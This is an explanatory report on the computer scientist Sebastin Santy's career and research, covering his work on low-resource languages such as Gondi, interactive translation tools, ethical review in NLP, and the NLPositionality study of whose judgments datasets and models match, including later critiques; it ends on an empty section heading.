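# Sebastin Santy: career and research

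## Career, collaborators and present position

Sebastin Santy is a computer scientist who studies which languages the data behind AI systems covers, whose judgments it records, and how researchers collect it from people. He studied in India, worked at Microsoft Research India, and then began a doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle, where he still belonged to a research group in late November 2026. His papers cover subjects as different as translation software, hate speech, image captions and the pay of online workers. Most of them are about whose writing, speech and judgments AI systems learn from, and how well those systems work for everyone else.

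On his university page, Santy describes his interests as lying at the intersection of natural language processing (NLP) and human-computer interaction (HCI). NLP researchers build systems that handle human language, such as translators and chatbots. HCI researchers study how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. NLP researchers mostly test a system on a fixed set of examples with known answers, while HCI researchers are more likely to watch people use it. Much of Santy's work applies HCI's attention to people to NLP's tests, by examining where the known answers came from.

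### Datasets, labels and annotators

Suppose a company wants software that detects hate speech. Its engineers gather several thousand posts and ask people, called annotators, to label each one as hateful or not. The posts and their labels form a dataset. The engineers then train a model, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the model's outputs match the labels as often as possible.

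Engineers usually test the model by holding back some of the labelled posts and counting how often its labels match the annotators'. The annotators' opinions therefore shape both the training and the test. If most of the annotators are young Americans, a high score means that the model's labels match those of young Americans. Older people in India could read the same posts differently without affecting the score.

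Large language models first learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, mostly from the web, which has far more English than any other language. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for building language technology, even if many people speak it. Gondi, a low-resource language that Santy worked on at Microsoft, has around 2.3 million speakers in south and central India.

### Early career and Microsoft Research India

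The earliest firm date in his career is 2018, when he spoke at a conference run by PyData for programmers who work with data. PyData introduced him as a final-year undergraduate at BITS Pilani, an Indian university known for engineering. He was then working on his bachelor's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and had won two places on Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to write open-source software. Santy says the two projects were the Julia programming language and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, but does not give the years. His talk was about using Julia to make the setup of research data repeatable.

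He also mentions spending time at University College London, again without giving a date. The stay was probably in 2018 or a little before, because ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists Emine Yilmaz, a professor there, as his co-author on a short student paper from 2019.

Santy then became an AI Center Fellow at Microsoft Research India. His first papers with colleagues there came out in 2019, and he still gave the lab as his address in April 2021. He wrote at least six papers with Monojit Choudhury, a senior researcher who works on multilingual language technology and its social consequences, and at least five with Kalika Bali, a senior researcher and linguist who works on speech and language technology for communities that the industry tends to neglect. Santy worked with one or both of them to survey how unevenly NLP research treats the world's languages, collect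 data in Gondi, and build an interface that helps human translators.

Two smaller projects from these years concern code-mixing, which means combining two or more languages in a single sentence. Many bilingual people do this often, but mostly in speech and informal messages, so researchers have little text to train models on. Sanket Shah, Pratik Joshi, Santy and Sunayana Sitaram built CoSSAT (2019), a tool for transcribing such speech. It runs speech recognisers that each handle only one language and lets the transcriber choose from their candidate words. In a trial, ten annotators transcribed Hindi-English recordings faster and more accurately with CoSSAT than with a traditional interface.

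The other project tested whether artificial code-mixed text can replace real code-mixed text in training. In *BERTologiCoMix*, Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) started with multilingual BERT, an early language model that covers about a hundred languages, and trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of text. They made the first kind by swapping words between a sentence and its translation without regard to grammar. For the second, they made only the swaps that a linguistic theory of code-mixing permits. The third was real writing from Twitter and online forums. Each copy was trained on 100,000 sentences, so that only the kind of text differed. The researchers then scored the models on eleven tests in English-Spanish and English-Hindi, including judging sentiment and answering questions.

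They concluded that real text brings the best improvement, but the scores support this only slightly. The model trained on real text beat the original model on seven of the eleven tests and lost on four. Its largest gain, 1.6 points on question answering, is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.9 points between repeated runs of that test. Its average over all eleven tests was 75.8, against 75.7 for both the original model and the one trained on careless word swaps. The model trained on grammatical swaps averaged 75.0, but one bad result accounts for the whole gap. Santy and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that weigh how strongly each word in a sentence bears on the others. Further training on any of the three kinds of text made the heads more responsive to code-mixed sentences. The experiment is now mainly of interest for its subject, since Santy returned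 in 2025, on a much larger scale, to the value of data that people produce naturally.

### The doctorate in Seattle

Santy's first adviser at the University of Washington was Katharina Reinecke, a professor of human-computer interaction. She studies how technology can work badly for people unlike the small groups that made it, such as people outside the West or those whose age, education or abilities differ from the average developer's. She has found such differences in scheduling software, online courses and online communities. Much of her evidence comes from LabintheWild, a website of experiments whose volunteers take part to learn something about themselves. Santy had spent his years at Microsoft working on languages that technology leaves out, and Reinecke's approach gave him a way to measure which groups of people are also excluded.

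He probably started in autumn 2021. On his page, Santy calls himself a second-year student and mentions the summer of 2022 as past, which fits a start in either 2021 or 2022. The earlier year is more likely because, when his main paper with Reinecke appeared in July 2023, volunteers on LabintheWild had been supplying judgments for it for more than a year.

That paper, NLPositionality, measured whose judgments datasets and models match. Its authors also included Maarten Sap, who studies how language models handle social norms and offensive language. Sap had worked with the Mosaic team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and Santy interned with the same team in the summer of 2022.

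In December 2023 Santy helped to teach a three-hour tutorial at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. The tutorial, *Designing, Learning from, and Evaluating Human-AI Interactions*, was meant to teach NLP researchers what HCI researchers already knew about presenting models to users. Wu, Yang and Santy (2023) argued that decisions about interfaces, or about the wording of an evaluation question, matter at least as much as algorithms and datasets, though the field often treats them as trivial. Machine translation was one of their four case studies. A standard accuracy score would not show that a translator may find a partly correct suggestion useful, or that some groups of users gain more from the same system than others do.

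The tutorial also covered how to choose participants for a study. The presenters said that workers on crowdsourcing platforms are hard to motivate and their answers need cleaning, that graduate students are easy to recruit for laboratory studies but represent a narrow slice of the public, and that testing with real users in a real setting is expensive. Wu and colleagues offered no solution beyond deciding who the intended users are and covering them well. Santy's biography in the proceedings lists his subject as design biases in NLP systems, which are differences in how well a system works for different groups that result from its makers' choices.

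His other paper with Reinecke from this period, *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024), is about helping researchers foresee the harm their inventions might do. An earlier interview study with twenty computer scientists had found that they wanted to consider such harm, but none actively used the existing tools for it. Those tools tend to present broad ethical questions and leave users to come up with examples. *BLIP* describes a system that supplies examples by collecting articles from technology magazines. It uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to pick out articles that describe an undesirable consequence of some technology, summarise the consequence and categorise it by the part of life it affects, such as health or politics. At publication the catalogue held about 5,700 summaries, which users could search, filter and save.

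The team tested BLIP with fifteen computer science researchers in two studies. Nine listed undesirable consequences in their broader field, such as social media, using their own knowledge, an online search and BLIP. BLIP added an average of seven to those they had found from memory and searching. The other six looked for problems relevant to their own projects, and all of them found several, in less than fifteen minutes on average. These groups are small, and researchers who can name more problems may still not design anything differently. The catalogue is also prone to the kind of gap Santy looks for in other people's datasets. The magazines that Pang and colleagues name as sources, MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, The Verge and WIRED, are all American, so a harm that mostly affects people elsewhere is less likely to be included.

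### The move to Sewoong Oh's group

BLIP came out in May 2024 with Reinecke as last author, the position computer scientists usually give to a project's senior researcher. Around the same time, Santy began publishing with two other professors at Washington. ML Anthology lists one of them, Ranjay Krishna, as last author on two of Santy's papers, one from 2024 about training image models on multilingual data and one from 2025 about how captions differ between languages. Krishna works on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and on how these systems can learn from people.

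Sewoong Oh, a co-author of the 2024 paper, works on the foundations of machine learning, including privacy, security and what he calls data-centric AI, which means improving a system by improving its data. White (2026) interviewed him for the university's blog, in *Mitigating security, privacy and safety risks of emerging technologies*, as a specialist in differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Oh's field is fairly different from Reinecke's, but he and Santy share an interest in data.

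The clearest sign of the shift is *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, February 2025), which argues that AI developers rely too much on pay to get good data from people. Santy is the first author and Oh the last. Reinecke is not an author, although the paper cites her LabintheWild as an example of a project that has kept its volunteers' trust for years.

By 30 November 2026, Oh was listing Santy as a current member of his group. He keeps the list up to date, including students who graduated in 2026 and interns for 2026–27. He labels visitors and interns, and names a second adviser for four of the other members. Santy's entry has neither a label nor a second adviser, so he is probably a doctoral student with Oh as his only adviser. Santy's own page still lists Reinecke as his adviser, but he wrote that text in his second year.

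None of the three has published a date or a reason for the change. The papers don't establish a date either, because doctoral students often write with professors other than their adviser, and Santy may have worked with Oh before joining the group. No thesis or job announcement from him had been found by early December 2026. If he started in autumn 2021, he was then in the sixth year of his doctorate.

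## Microsoft Research India: languages that technology leaves out

At Microsoft Research India, Santy worked mostly on languages for which NLP researchers have little data. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure gaps in data across the world's languages. For example, it compared Dutch, which had around 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which had around 18 million. Dutch had about two million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language datasets to Somali's two. Pratik Joshi, Santy and Amar Budhiraja contributed equally to the paper.

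### Six classes of language

The team sorted languages by plotting them on two counts and dividing the plot into six regions. The first count was the number of labelled datasets, such as sentences paired with translations, in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). The second was the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text.

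| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
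| 4 | The Underdogs | As much text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | A great deal of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88.17% of the languages in the table and about one in seven of the speakers. The seven languages in class 5 have a third of the speakers. The table leaves out well over half of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and most of the omitted languages are probably no better off than those in class 0.

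The team counted unlabelled text because of a recent change in how models learn. Older systems mostly needed labelled examples in the language they were built for. Multilingual BERT and similar models can sometimes learn a task in a language such as Indonesian from plain Indonesian text and labelled examples only in English. Joshi and colleagues expected this to help languages in class 3, which have the text but not the labels. They thought it would leave class 0 languages further behind, and that bringing those languages into the digital world was probably impossible.

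They also checked whether the neglected languages differ in grammar from the rest. A database compiled by linguists describes languages by 192 features, such as the order of verb and object, and divides each feature into several categories. Of the 1,139 categories, 549 occurred in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5, so a model trained only on the better-supplied languages would have no examples of them. Amharic, in class 2, has nine of these categories, while Arabic, a related language, has none. In an earlier test of matching sentences across languages, the error rate was 61% from English to Amharic and 8% from English to Arabic. But Amharic also has much less data than Arabic, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from grammar.

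### Which languages researchers write about

Conference papers can draw money and attention to a language. The team therefore collected papers going back to 1990 from eleven conferences, journals and workshop series, and recorded which languages each paper mentioned. To measure how evenly a conference spread its attention in a given year, they turned the mentions into shares that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

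H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is one language's share, and the sum runs over all the languages. Suppose papers mention only two languages. If one has 90% of the mentions, the entropy is 0.33. If each has half, it is 0.69, the highest possible value for two languages.

By this measure, the workshops and LREC, a conference on language resources, were the most diverse. Entropy also rose sharply during the 2010s at LREC and three other conferences, including ACL, one of the most important in NLP. The team thought growing interest in methods that work across languages might explain the rise. However, the measure counts passing mentions and misses English in papers that study it without naming it.

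The team also ranked languages by how often papers at each conference mentioned them, because entropy does not show which languages get the attention. For each class, they averaged the reciprocals of its languages' ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) and inverted the average. A low result means the class has languages near the top. At ACL, the results were 725 for class 0, 372 for class 1, 157 for class 2, 63 for class 3, 20 for class 4 and 3 for class 5.

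These numbers exaggerate the gap, because the score depends on how many languages a class contains. Seven languages in the top seven places would score about 2.7, so class 5 did almost as well as it could. The 2,191 languages of class 0 would score about 265 even if they took the top 2,191 places, and about 1,030 if they took the bottom places among all the classed languages. A score of 725 is poor, but it isn't meaningfully 240 times worse than a score of 3. The measure works better for comparing conferences on the same class, such as class 1, where LREC scored 261 and ACL scored 372.

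The team then looked for researchers who specialise in particular languages. They trained a small neural network on titles and abstracts to place authors, languages and conferences on a kind of map, with related ones close together. Class 0 languages tended to have the most specialised authors nearby, which the team took as a hopeful sign. The evidence is weak, since few papers mention those languages and their positions on the map are unreliable. The same method suggested that Javanese, Igbo and Burmese had little focused research, though each has millions of speakers.

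Joshi and colleagues proposed adding questions about language to the forms for authors and reviewers. Authors would have to say whether their methods work for a range of languages and whether their findings help to include more of them. The team preferred this to separate conference tracks for low-resource languages, which they feared would isolate those languages further. The questions would take little effort and might make authors more careful about calling a system universal, but an author with data only in English could answer honestly and change nothing.

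### How well the classification holds up

Researchers still cite the classification. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) cites it, along with a 2024 study, for the claim that as few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models.

The counts behind the classes are rough, though. A dataset of 500 sentences adds as much to a language's total as one of five million, regardless of quality. The team counted datasets because adding up examples would also mislead. A translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, a question-answering system may need only about 100,000 examples, and speech data is measured in hours. The catalogues also leave out data published elsewhere.

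Wikipedia is an equally rough guide to how much text a language has. Speakers may write a great deal in newspapers and messages but few encyclopaedia articles. A language can also have many articles that its speakers didn't write. The team placed Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, in class 3, a group it credited with thriving online communities, but a computer program wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia.

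In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues measured the gap differently. They counted the models and datasets for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, using archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025. They found that the gap had widened, with English gaining up to 50,000 models in a year while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four.

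Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin had 10 models for about 85 million speakers. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. When languages are ranked by number of models, the number falls much more steeply after the 116th language, and most languages above that point have official status somewhere. Support from governments, schools and publishers therefore seems to matter a good deal, and the six classes do not account for it.

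A single multilingual model can be listed as covering hundreds of languages, which may distort the totals. Occhini and colleagues repeated the count using only models and datasets each made for a single language. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same amount and close to 1 when one language has nearly everything, rose from 0.91 to 0.97.

As they acknowledge, these counts show where developers put their effort, not how well the models work. One more English model makes little difference to English speakers, who already have thousands. A better multilingual model may help speakers of dozens of small languages, yet it adds only one to each language's total. The gap in what people can do with the technology may therefore have grown much less than the gap in the number of models. The 2026 results support the 2020 paper's main claim, that a few languages have most of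 the resources, but they don't test whether six classes are the right way to divide the rest.

### Collecting data in Gondi

Santy and his colleagues also tried to produce data for Gondi, one of the neglected languages. Gondi is mainly spoken and has no standard form. Its speakers live in six Indian states, and each dialect has absorbed so much of the state's main language that people from different areas can struggle to understand each other. Some everyday things, such as water, have as many as eight names.

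*Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Low Resource Language Communities* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier successes and failures, using Gondi as its example. According to *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali, 2021), the 2019 paper argues that researchers should judge such technology by its social and economic benefits to users rather than by its accuracy, and should work closely with the community when introducing it.

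*Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Santy and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways of collecting data, each also meant to give Gondi speakers something useful. The researchers worked with CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism service that had been holding workshops on Gondi vocabulary since 2014. At one of these workshops, in 2018, more than 80 people produced a dictionary of 3,500 words, which became a phone app. At another, 20 people spent ten days translating 230 children's books (about 8,000 sentences) from Hindi.

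The team then built Adivasi Radio, an app that let people translate at home and find news and stories in Gondi. In its first month, seven people supplied 601 translations, 493 of them from one person. The fourth method was a telephone quiz in Gondi about voting, which rewarded correct answers with phone credit. It reached 557 callers, only about 8% of them women.

The team collected just under 12,000 translated words and sentences and identified more than 650 community members who might help in future. The book workshop supplied about two-thirds of the translations. Most of the community members were quiz callers, who had not shown that they could translate or wanted to. The team cited an estimate that a translation system needs at least 100,000 translated sentences, so the project was still far from its target.

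A follow-up with the same main title, *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022), reported more than 60,000 translations, mostly from the app and WhatsApp. The team could use only 26,240 of them. Some contributors had skipped sentences or typed gibberish, and many WhatsApp users had written in the Latin alphabet instead of the Devanagari script the team needed.

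For a while the team paid WhatsApp users for each sentence. Some of the most committed translators, who were spending over ten minutes on a single sentence, stopped when they saw others earn more for careless work. The team discarded nearly 12,000 sentences and went back to volunteers and CGNet Swara's staff. Unpaid work also varied in quality. When Gondi speakers rated samples of the remaining data, the book workshop averaged 65 out of 100, the app 59 and WhatsApp 37. The workshop participants were unpaid, but they also worked under supervision and in groups that argued over the right word, so it is unclear from the ratings how much was due to their motivation and how much to the teamwork.

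The team used the data to train a Hindi-to-Gondi translation model, whose output averaged 63 in the same kind of rating. The model usually kept the meaning but made spelling and punctuation mistakes. It also mixed dialects, because the team had not checked which dialect each translation in the data was in. Dialects were a problem in the dictionary too. A child who knew only the local word for water might not find it there, because the editors had chosen a more common one. Mehta and colleagues concluded that they had promoted "everyone's language that became nobody's language".

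### Suggesting translations as a person types

A mediocre translation model can still be useful if a person corrects it while it translates. Santy, Dandapat and colleagues (2019) built INMT (interactive neural machine translation), a tool for doing this between English and five Indian languages: Bengali, Hindi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu.

An ordinary translation model writes one word at a time. At each step it estimates how probable every possible next word is, given the original sentence and the words it has written so far. INMT replaces the model's earlier words with those of the human translator:

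p(next word | original sentence, words the translator has entered)

Whenever the translator departs from the suggested wording, the model works out the rest of the sentence again from that point.

The translator sees a complete draft in grey and a menu of up to five short continuations. The program finds them by beam search, which follows several of the most probable word sequences at once. It searches to the end of the sentence for the draft but only two words ahead for the menu, because longer suggestions tend to be almost identical. When the translator has typed part of a word, the program can restrict the menu to words that begin with those letters. It can also favour words with similar spellings to allow for typing mistakes.

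In one example from Hindi, the first draft begins "Similarly". When the translator picks "In the" from the menu, the draft changes to one that begins "In the same way". The finished sentence takes 10 keystrokes instead of 60. For all five languages, Santy and colleagues estimated a saving of around 30%. They calculated this by comparing the fewest possible keystrokes with and without suggestions, and did not time anyone using the tool. The estimate therefore ignores the time people spend reading suggestions and the good suggestions they miss.

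Their own scores do not support their statement that once the translator had supplied 40% of a sentence, the rest of the draft was almost always perfectly correct. At that point, the drafts scored 62 out of 100 for Hindi to English and only 42 for Telugu to English on BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches human translations.

*Language Translation as a Socio-Technical System* (Ganu, Shah and colleagues, including Santy, 2021) uses case studies of people translating with such tools to argue that how well a system works depends not only on its accuracy but also on who is translating, who will read the result and what they need it for. Mukhija and colleagues, two of whom had worked on those case studies, reported that constant suggestions disrupted translators' thinking and that the design ignored low internet bandwidth.

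Santy's former colleagues later addressed both problems. In *INMT-Lite*, Diddee, Shukla and colleagues (2024) built a version that works offline and tested several ways of showing suggestions with 18 Gondi speakers. The tool helped people type less and finish sooner, without a significant loss of quality. They accepted suggestions most often when the screen showed a fixed set of words from the model's translation. Menus of possible next words saved the least typing, and people found the drop-down menu intrusive and slow. That menu is the design closest to Santy's original interface, so the trial supports the idea behind INMT more than it supports that interface.

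### Ethical review in NLP research

Projects like these depend on people who translate, label or write the text that researchers use. Many institutions have an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), that examines studies involving people before they begin. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) examined how often NLP researchers use these committees. They searched papers from the main NLP conferences, journals and workshops for six terms, including "ethics committee", "consent form" and "IRB", and checked by hand the 210 papers they found, published up to 2019. They judged that about 94% of these had obtained approval, although 29 of the 210 mentioned a consent form but no committee.

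Less than 0.8% of the papers published since 2006 reported approval, and less than 1.3% of those published since 2016 did. At CHI, the leading HCI conference, about 35% of papers in 2019 and 2020 mentioned ethical review or consent forms.

The comparison with CHI is not quite fair, because more than 65% of CHI papers include a study of users. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) calls the low NLP figure unsurprising, since many NLP papers involve no direct contact with people and would not need review. Approval is also an imperfect sign of good practice. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) notes that laws and institutional rules differ between countries, and some boards lack the expertise to judge whether a project is legal.

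Few papers reported approval even in areas likely to involve people or their data. At ACL in 2020, one of 42 papers on datasets and evaluation did so, as did three of 24 in computational social science. These are small numbers from a single conference, but they suggest that the low overall share is not only due to papers that didn't need review.

Santy and colleagues were especially concerned about the reuse of data. They examined 58 non-workshop papers in detail. Researchers had sought approval to collect data in 24 of them and to annotate it in 20, but to use existing data for a new purpose in only one. People who agree to one use of their words have not necessarily agreed to another, and researchers who download an existing dataset may never have contact with those people.

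## NLPositionality: measuring whose judgments datasets and models match

In Seattle, Santy moved from studying how much data each language has to studying whose judgments that data records. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues compared two English datasets and five models with the judgments of volunteers in 87 countries. They concluded that the datasets and models mostly match the judgments of people who are Western, White, college-educated and young. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of that conclusion than for others.

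### Positionality and design bias

Positionality is the perspective a person holds because of their identity, background and experience. Santy and his co-authors apply the word to datasets and models too, because these can reflect the perspectives of the people who made them.

NLPositionality gives the example of two imaginary users of Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. The tool works better for Carl, who is from the United States, than for Aditya, who is from India. A researcher born in the United States will probably start with comments in American English. Without anyone intending it, the resulting tool may then miss "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists that combines "press" and "prostitute".

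The paper distinguishes a design bias like this one from a social bias, which already exists in society. For example, a model that associates doctors with men and nurses with women reproduces a social bias, while captioning software that fails to transcribe women's speech has a design bias.

Outsiders can rarely see the choices behind a system, especially a commercial one. The team therefore measured how closely each system's output agreed with the judgments of different groups of people. This method can reveal a mismatch, but not which choice caused it.

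### Collecting and comparing the judgments

The team took 300 items each from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday actions rated for acceptability, and Dynahate, a dataset of statements labelled as hateful or not. They chose Social Chemistry actions on which the original annotators expected the public to be evenly split, and Dynahate statements from the later rounds of collection, which contain subtler hate. These choices make disagreement more likely, so the gaps between groups may be larger than in the full datasets.

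The study recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, under headings such as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" They gave details such as their age, education and the country they had lived in longest. Each then rated 25 actions on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", or judged whether 15 statements were hate speech. After each answer, they saw how an AI system and other people from their country had responded. This comparison was their reward for taking part, but it may also have influenced their later answers, bringing them closer to those of their compatriots.

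By 25 May 2023, 1,096 volunteers had given 16,299 answers, 11,294 about social acceptability and 5,005 about hate speech. The volunteers came from 87 countries, but roughly three-quarters of the answers were from people who had lived longest in an English-speaking country.

The researchers averaged each group's answers to each item. For "Telling a woman what to do", for example, women averaged −1.33 and men −0.38, where zero means "It's okay" and negative numbers mean that it is bad. They then compared each group's averages with the dataset's labels or a model's outputs by calculating Pearson's r:

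r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the group's average for an item, y is the label or output for the same item, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all items. The result is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Pearson's r measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it ignores any constant difference between them. If one group rated every statement a point more hateful than the dataset's labels, r could still be 1, although a filter built from that dataset would be too lenient for the group.

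With dozens of groups, some correlations will look meaningful by chance. The team therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests. Dividing 0.001 by the 49 groups in the results gives the team's threshold of about 0.00002. Passing it is strong evidence that a group's r is not zero, but doesn't show that it differs from another group's r.

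### Who matched best

The table gives r for some of the groups. Each person's region is based on the country where they had lived longest. The regions come from the World Values Survey, which groups countries by their values and calls one group of East Asian countries "Confucian". Only people in the United States were asked about ethnicity.

| Group | Social Chemistry labels | GPT-4 on the same actions | Dynahate labels | GPT-4 on the same statements |
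|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Confucian countries | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Baltic countries | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Latin America | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Non-native English speakers | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
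| Black | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

People from English-speaking countries matched both datasets best, and native English speakers matched them better than non-native speakers did. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, showed a similar pattern on social acceptability, but its hate speech judgments did not match any group's especially well. The GPT-4 results come from one simple prompt for each task.

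The regional differences do not simply favor Western countries. On Social Chemistry, agreement scores for people from Confucian countries were within 0.01 of those for people from English-speaking countries and well above those for people from Protestant Europe. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, agreed more with people from Baltic countries (0.72) than with people from English-speaking countries (0.61).

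The results for Perspective API, the tool in the story of Carl and Aditya, give that story little support. Its correlation (r) was 0.33 for English-speaking countries and 0.20 for West and South Asia, but the 0.20 rests on only 116 answers and was not significant. By ethnicity, the correlation was lowest for White volunteers, at 0.29, and between 0.31 and 0.39 for most other groups.

### How much of the gap could be noise

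An average of one or two answers depends heavily on who happened to reply. This randomness tends to lower r even for a group that agrees with the dataset. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 answers per Social Chemistry item, while people from Latin America gave 281 in total, or about one per item.

Santy and colleagues warned that some groups were small, but did not adjust r for group size. The estimates below are roughly adjusted for it, and were calculated for this report from the paper's published figures.

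For each group, the paper reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if members always agree with each other and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Suppose alpha is roughly the reliability of a single answer. The reliability of an average of k answers is then

reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

and the expected r is the group's underlying agreement with the dataset multiplied by the square root of this reliability.

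For English-speaking countries, alpha is 0.51, so an average of 28 answers has a reliability of about 0.97, and the reported r of 0.76 implies an underlying agreement of about 0.77. For Latin America, alpha is 0.33. If people there had the same underlying agreement with the dataset, one answer per item would give an r of 0.77 × √0.33, or about 0.44. The reported r is 0.45, so noise could account for the whole gap between the two groups.

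For Baltic countries, where alpha is 0.41, the same calculation predicts about 0.50, but the reported figure is 0.73. People there therefore seem to agree with the dataset at least as much as people from English-speaking countries do. Noise may explain some regional gaps, but it cannot explain the whole ranking.

Even the Latin American result is uncertain, because the calculation assumes that the answers were spread evenly over the 300 items. The website deliberately gave volunteers some items that others in their group had already rated. GPT-4's r of 0.47 for Latin America was not statistically significant, which suggests that the group had rated no more than about 75 items. If so, each item had nearly four answers on average, and equal agreement would produce an r of about 0.62, so the reported 0.45 would be a real sign of lower agreement.

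The gap between native and non-native speakers is better supported, since non-native speakers gave about seven answers per Social Chemistry item. With equal agreement, their r would be about 0.70, but the reported figure is 0.62. For Dynahate, the expected figure is 0.55 and the reported one is 0.46. Noise therefore explains only part of the gap in both datasets.

The claim about younger people is weaker. On Social Chemistry, r was 0.74 for people in their twenties and 0.66 for people in their thirties, who gave about a fifth as many answers. Having fewer answers lowers r, so the older group's r would be about 0.67 even if both groups agreed with the dataset equally. NLPositionality also argues that datasets tend to match their original annotators, but most of Social Chemistry's annotators were in their thirties, not their twenties.

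The paper describes non-binary people as the gender group that matched least well, but this may partly reflect how few answers they gave. They averaged about three per Social Chemistry item, while men and women each averaged about 14. Noise cannot explain why White volunteers ranked last among ethnic groups for Perspective API, because they gave far more answers than any other group.

### A second look at the same data

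The most direct published critique is *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, by Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024). They had two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the posts in five datasets of offensive or hateful language, including the hate speech data from NLPositionality. Together, the datasets held about 220,000 human answers.

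Most differences between groups appeared in some datasets and vanished or reversed in others. The models matched women better than men in four datasets and worse in the fifth. In the original study, GPT-4's hate speech judgments matched Asian Americans slightly better than White people, at 0.39 against 0.38. On the same data, GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 for Asian annotators and 0.66 for White annotators. Only the gap between White and Black annotators held in all five datasets, with the models matching White annotators better. This result depended on averaging each group's answers rather than taking the majority answer.

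Averages tend to favour White annotators, who usually supply the most answers. Alipour and colleagues also analysed individual answers, which avoids this problem. The gap between Black and White annotators seems real but small. After they allowed for other factors, such as how much people disagreed about a post, the odds that a model gave exactly the same answer as the annotator were about 11% lower for a Black annotator than for a White one.

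Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained very little of the variation in these matches. Adding the other factors raised the measure of fit from 0.015 to 0.213. Part of that increase is almost automatic, because one added factor was how close a person's answer came to their group's average, and a model whose answers reflect common opinion will match typical answers more often. The analysis shows that demographic groups are a poor guide to whether a model will agree with a particular person, but the original group differences could still be real.

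### What the team recommended

Santy and colleagues also said that people within a demographic group hold varied beliefs, and that asking about those beliefs might capture positionality better. Their averages hide this variation, and they did not analyze combinations of traits, such as age and ethnicity. They noted that LabintheWild reaches only people who are online and choose to take part, and that a single scale is a crude way to record a moral judgment. The researchers all lived in the United States and acknowledged that they knew about the harm from design bias mostly through research rather than experience.

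"NLPositionality" advised researchers to document their design choices, describe their own backgrounds and recruit more varied annotators. It also recommended that communities a system might harm help design it. It argued that datasets should include each annotator's answer instead of only the majority's, so that later users can see the disagreement.

The team thought NLP could be inclusive without every system working for everyone. It praised specialised projects such as MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names in African languages, because their makers had deliberately chosen whom to serve. On this view, a low r is not in itself a fault. A filter for an Indian forum should match Indian users' judgments, even if that makes it worse for Carl. The problem arises when a company offers the same filter to Carl and to Indian users but tests it only on people like Carl.

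*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, lists NLPositionality among the datasets that keep individual answers along with details about the people who gave them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, cites NLPositionality for the claim that datasets and models disproportionately reflect White, Western, college-educated perspectives. It also argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses disagreements within a community, an objection that also applies to NLPositionality's group averages.

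### Whose judgments newer models match

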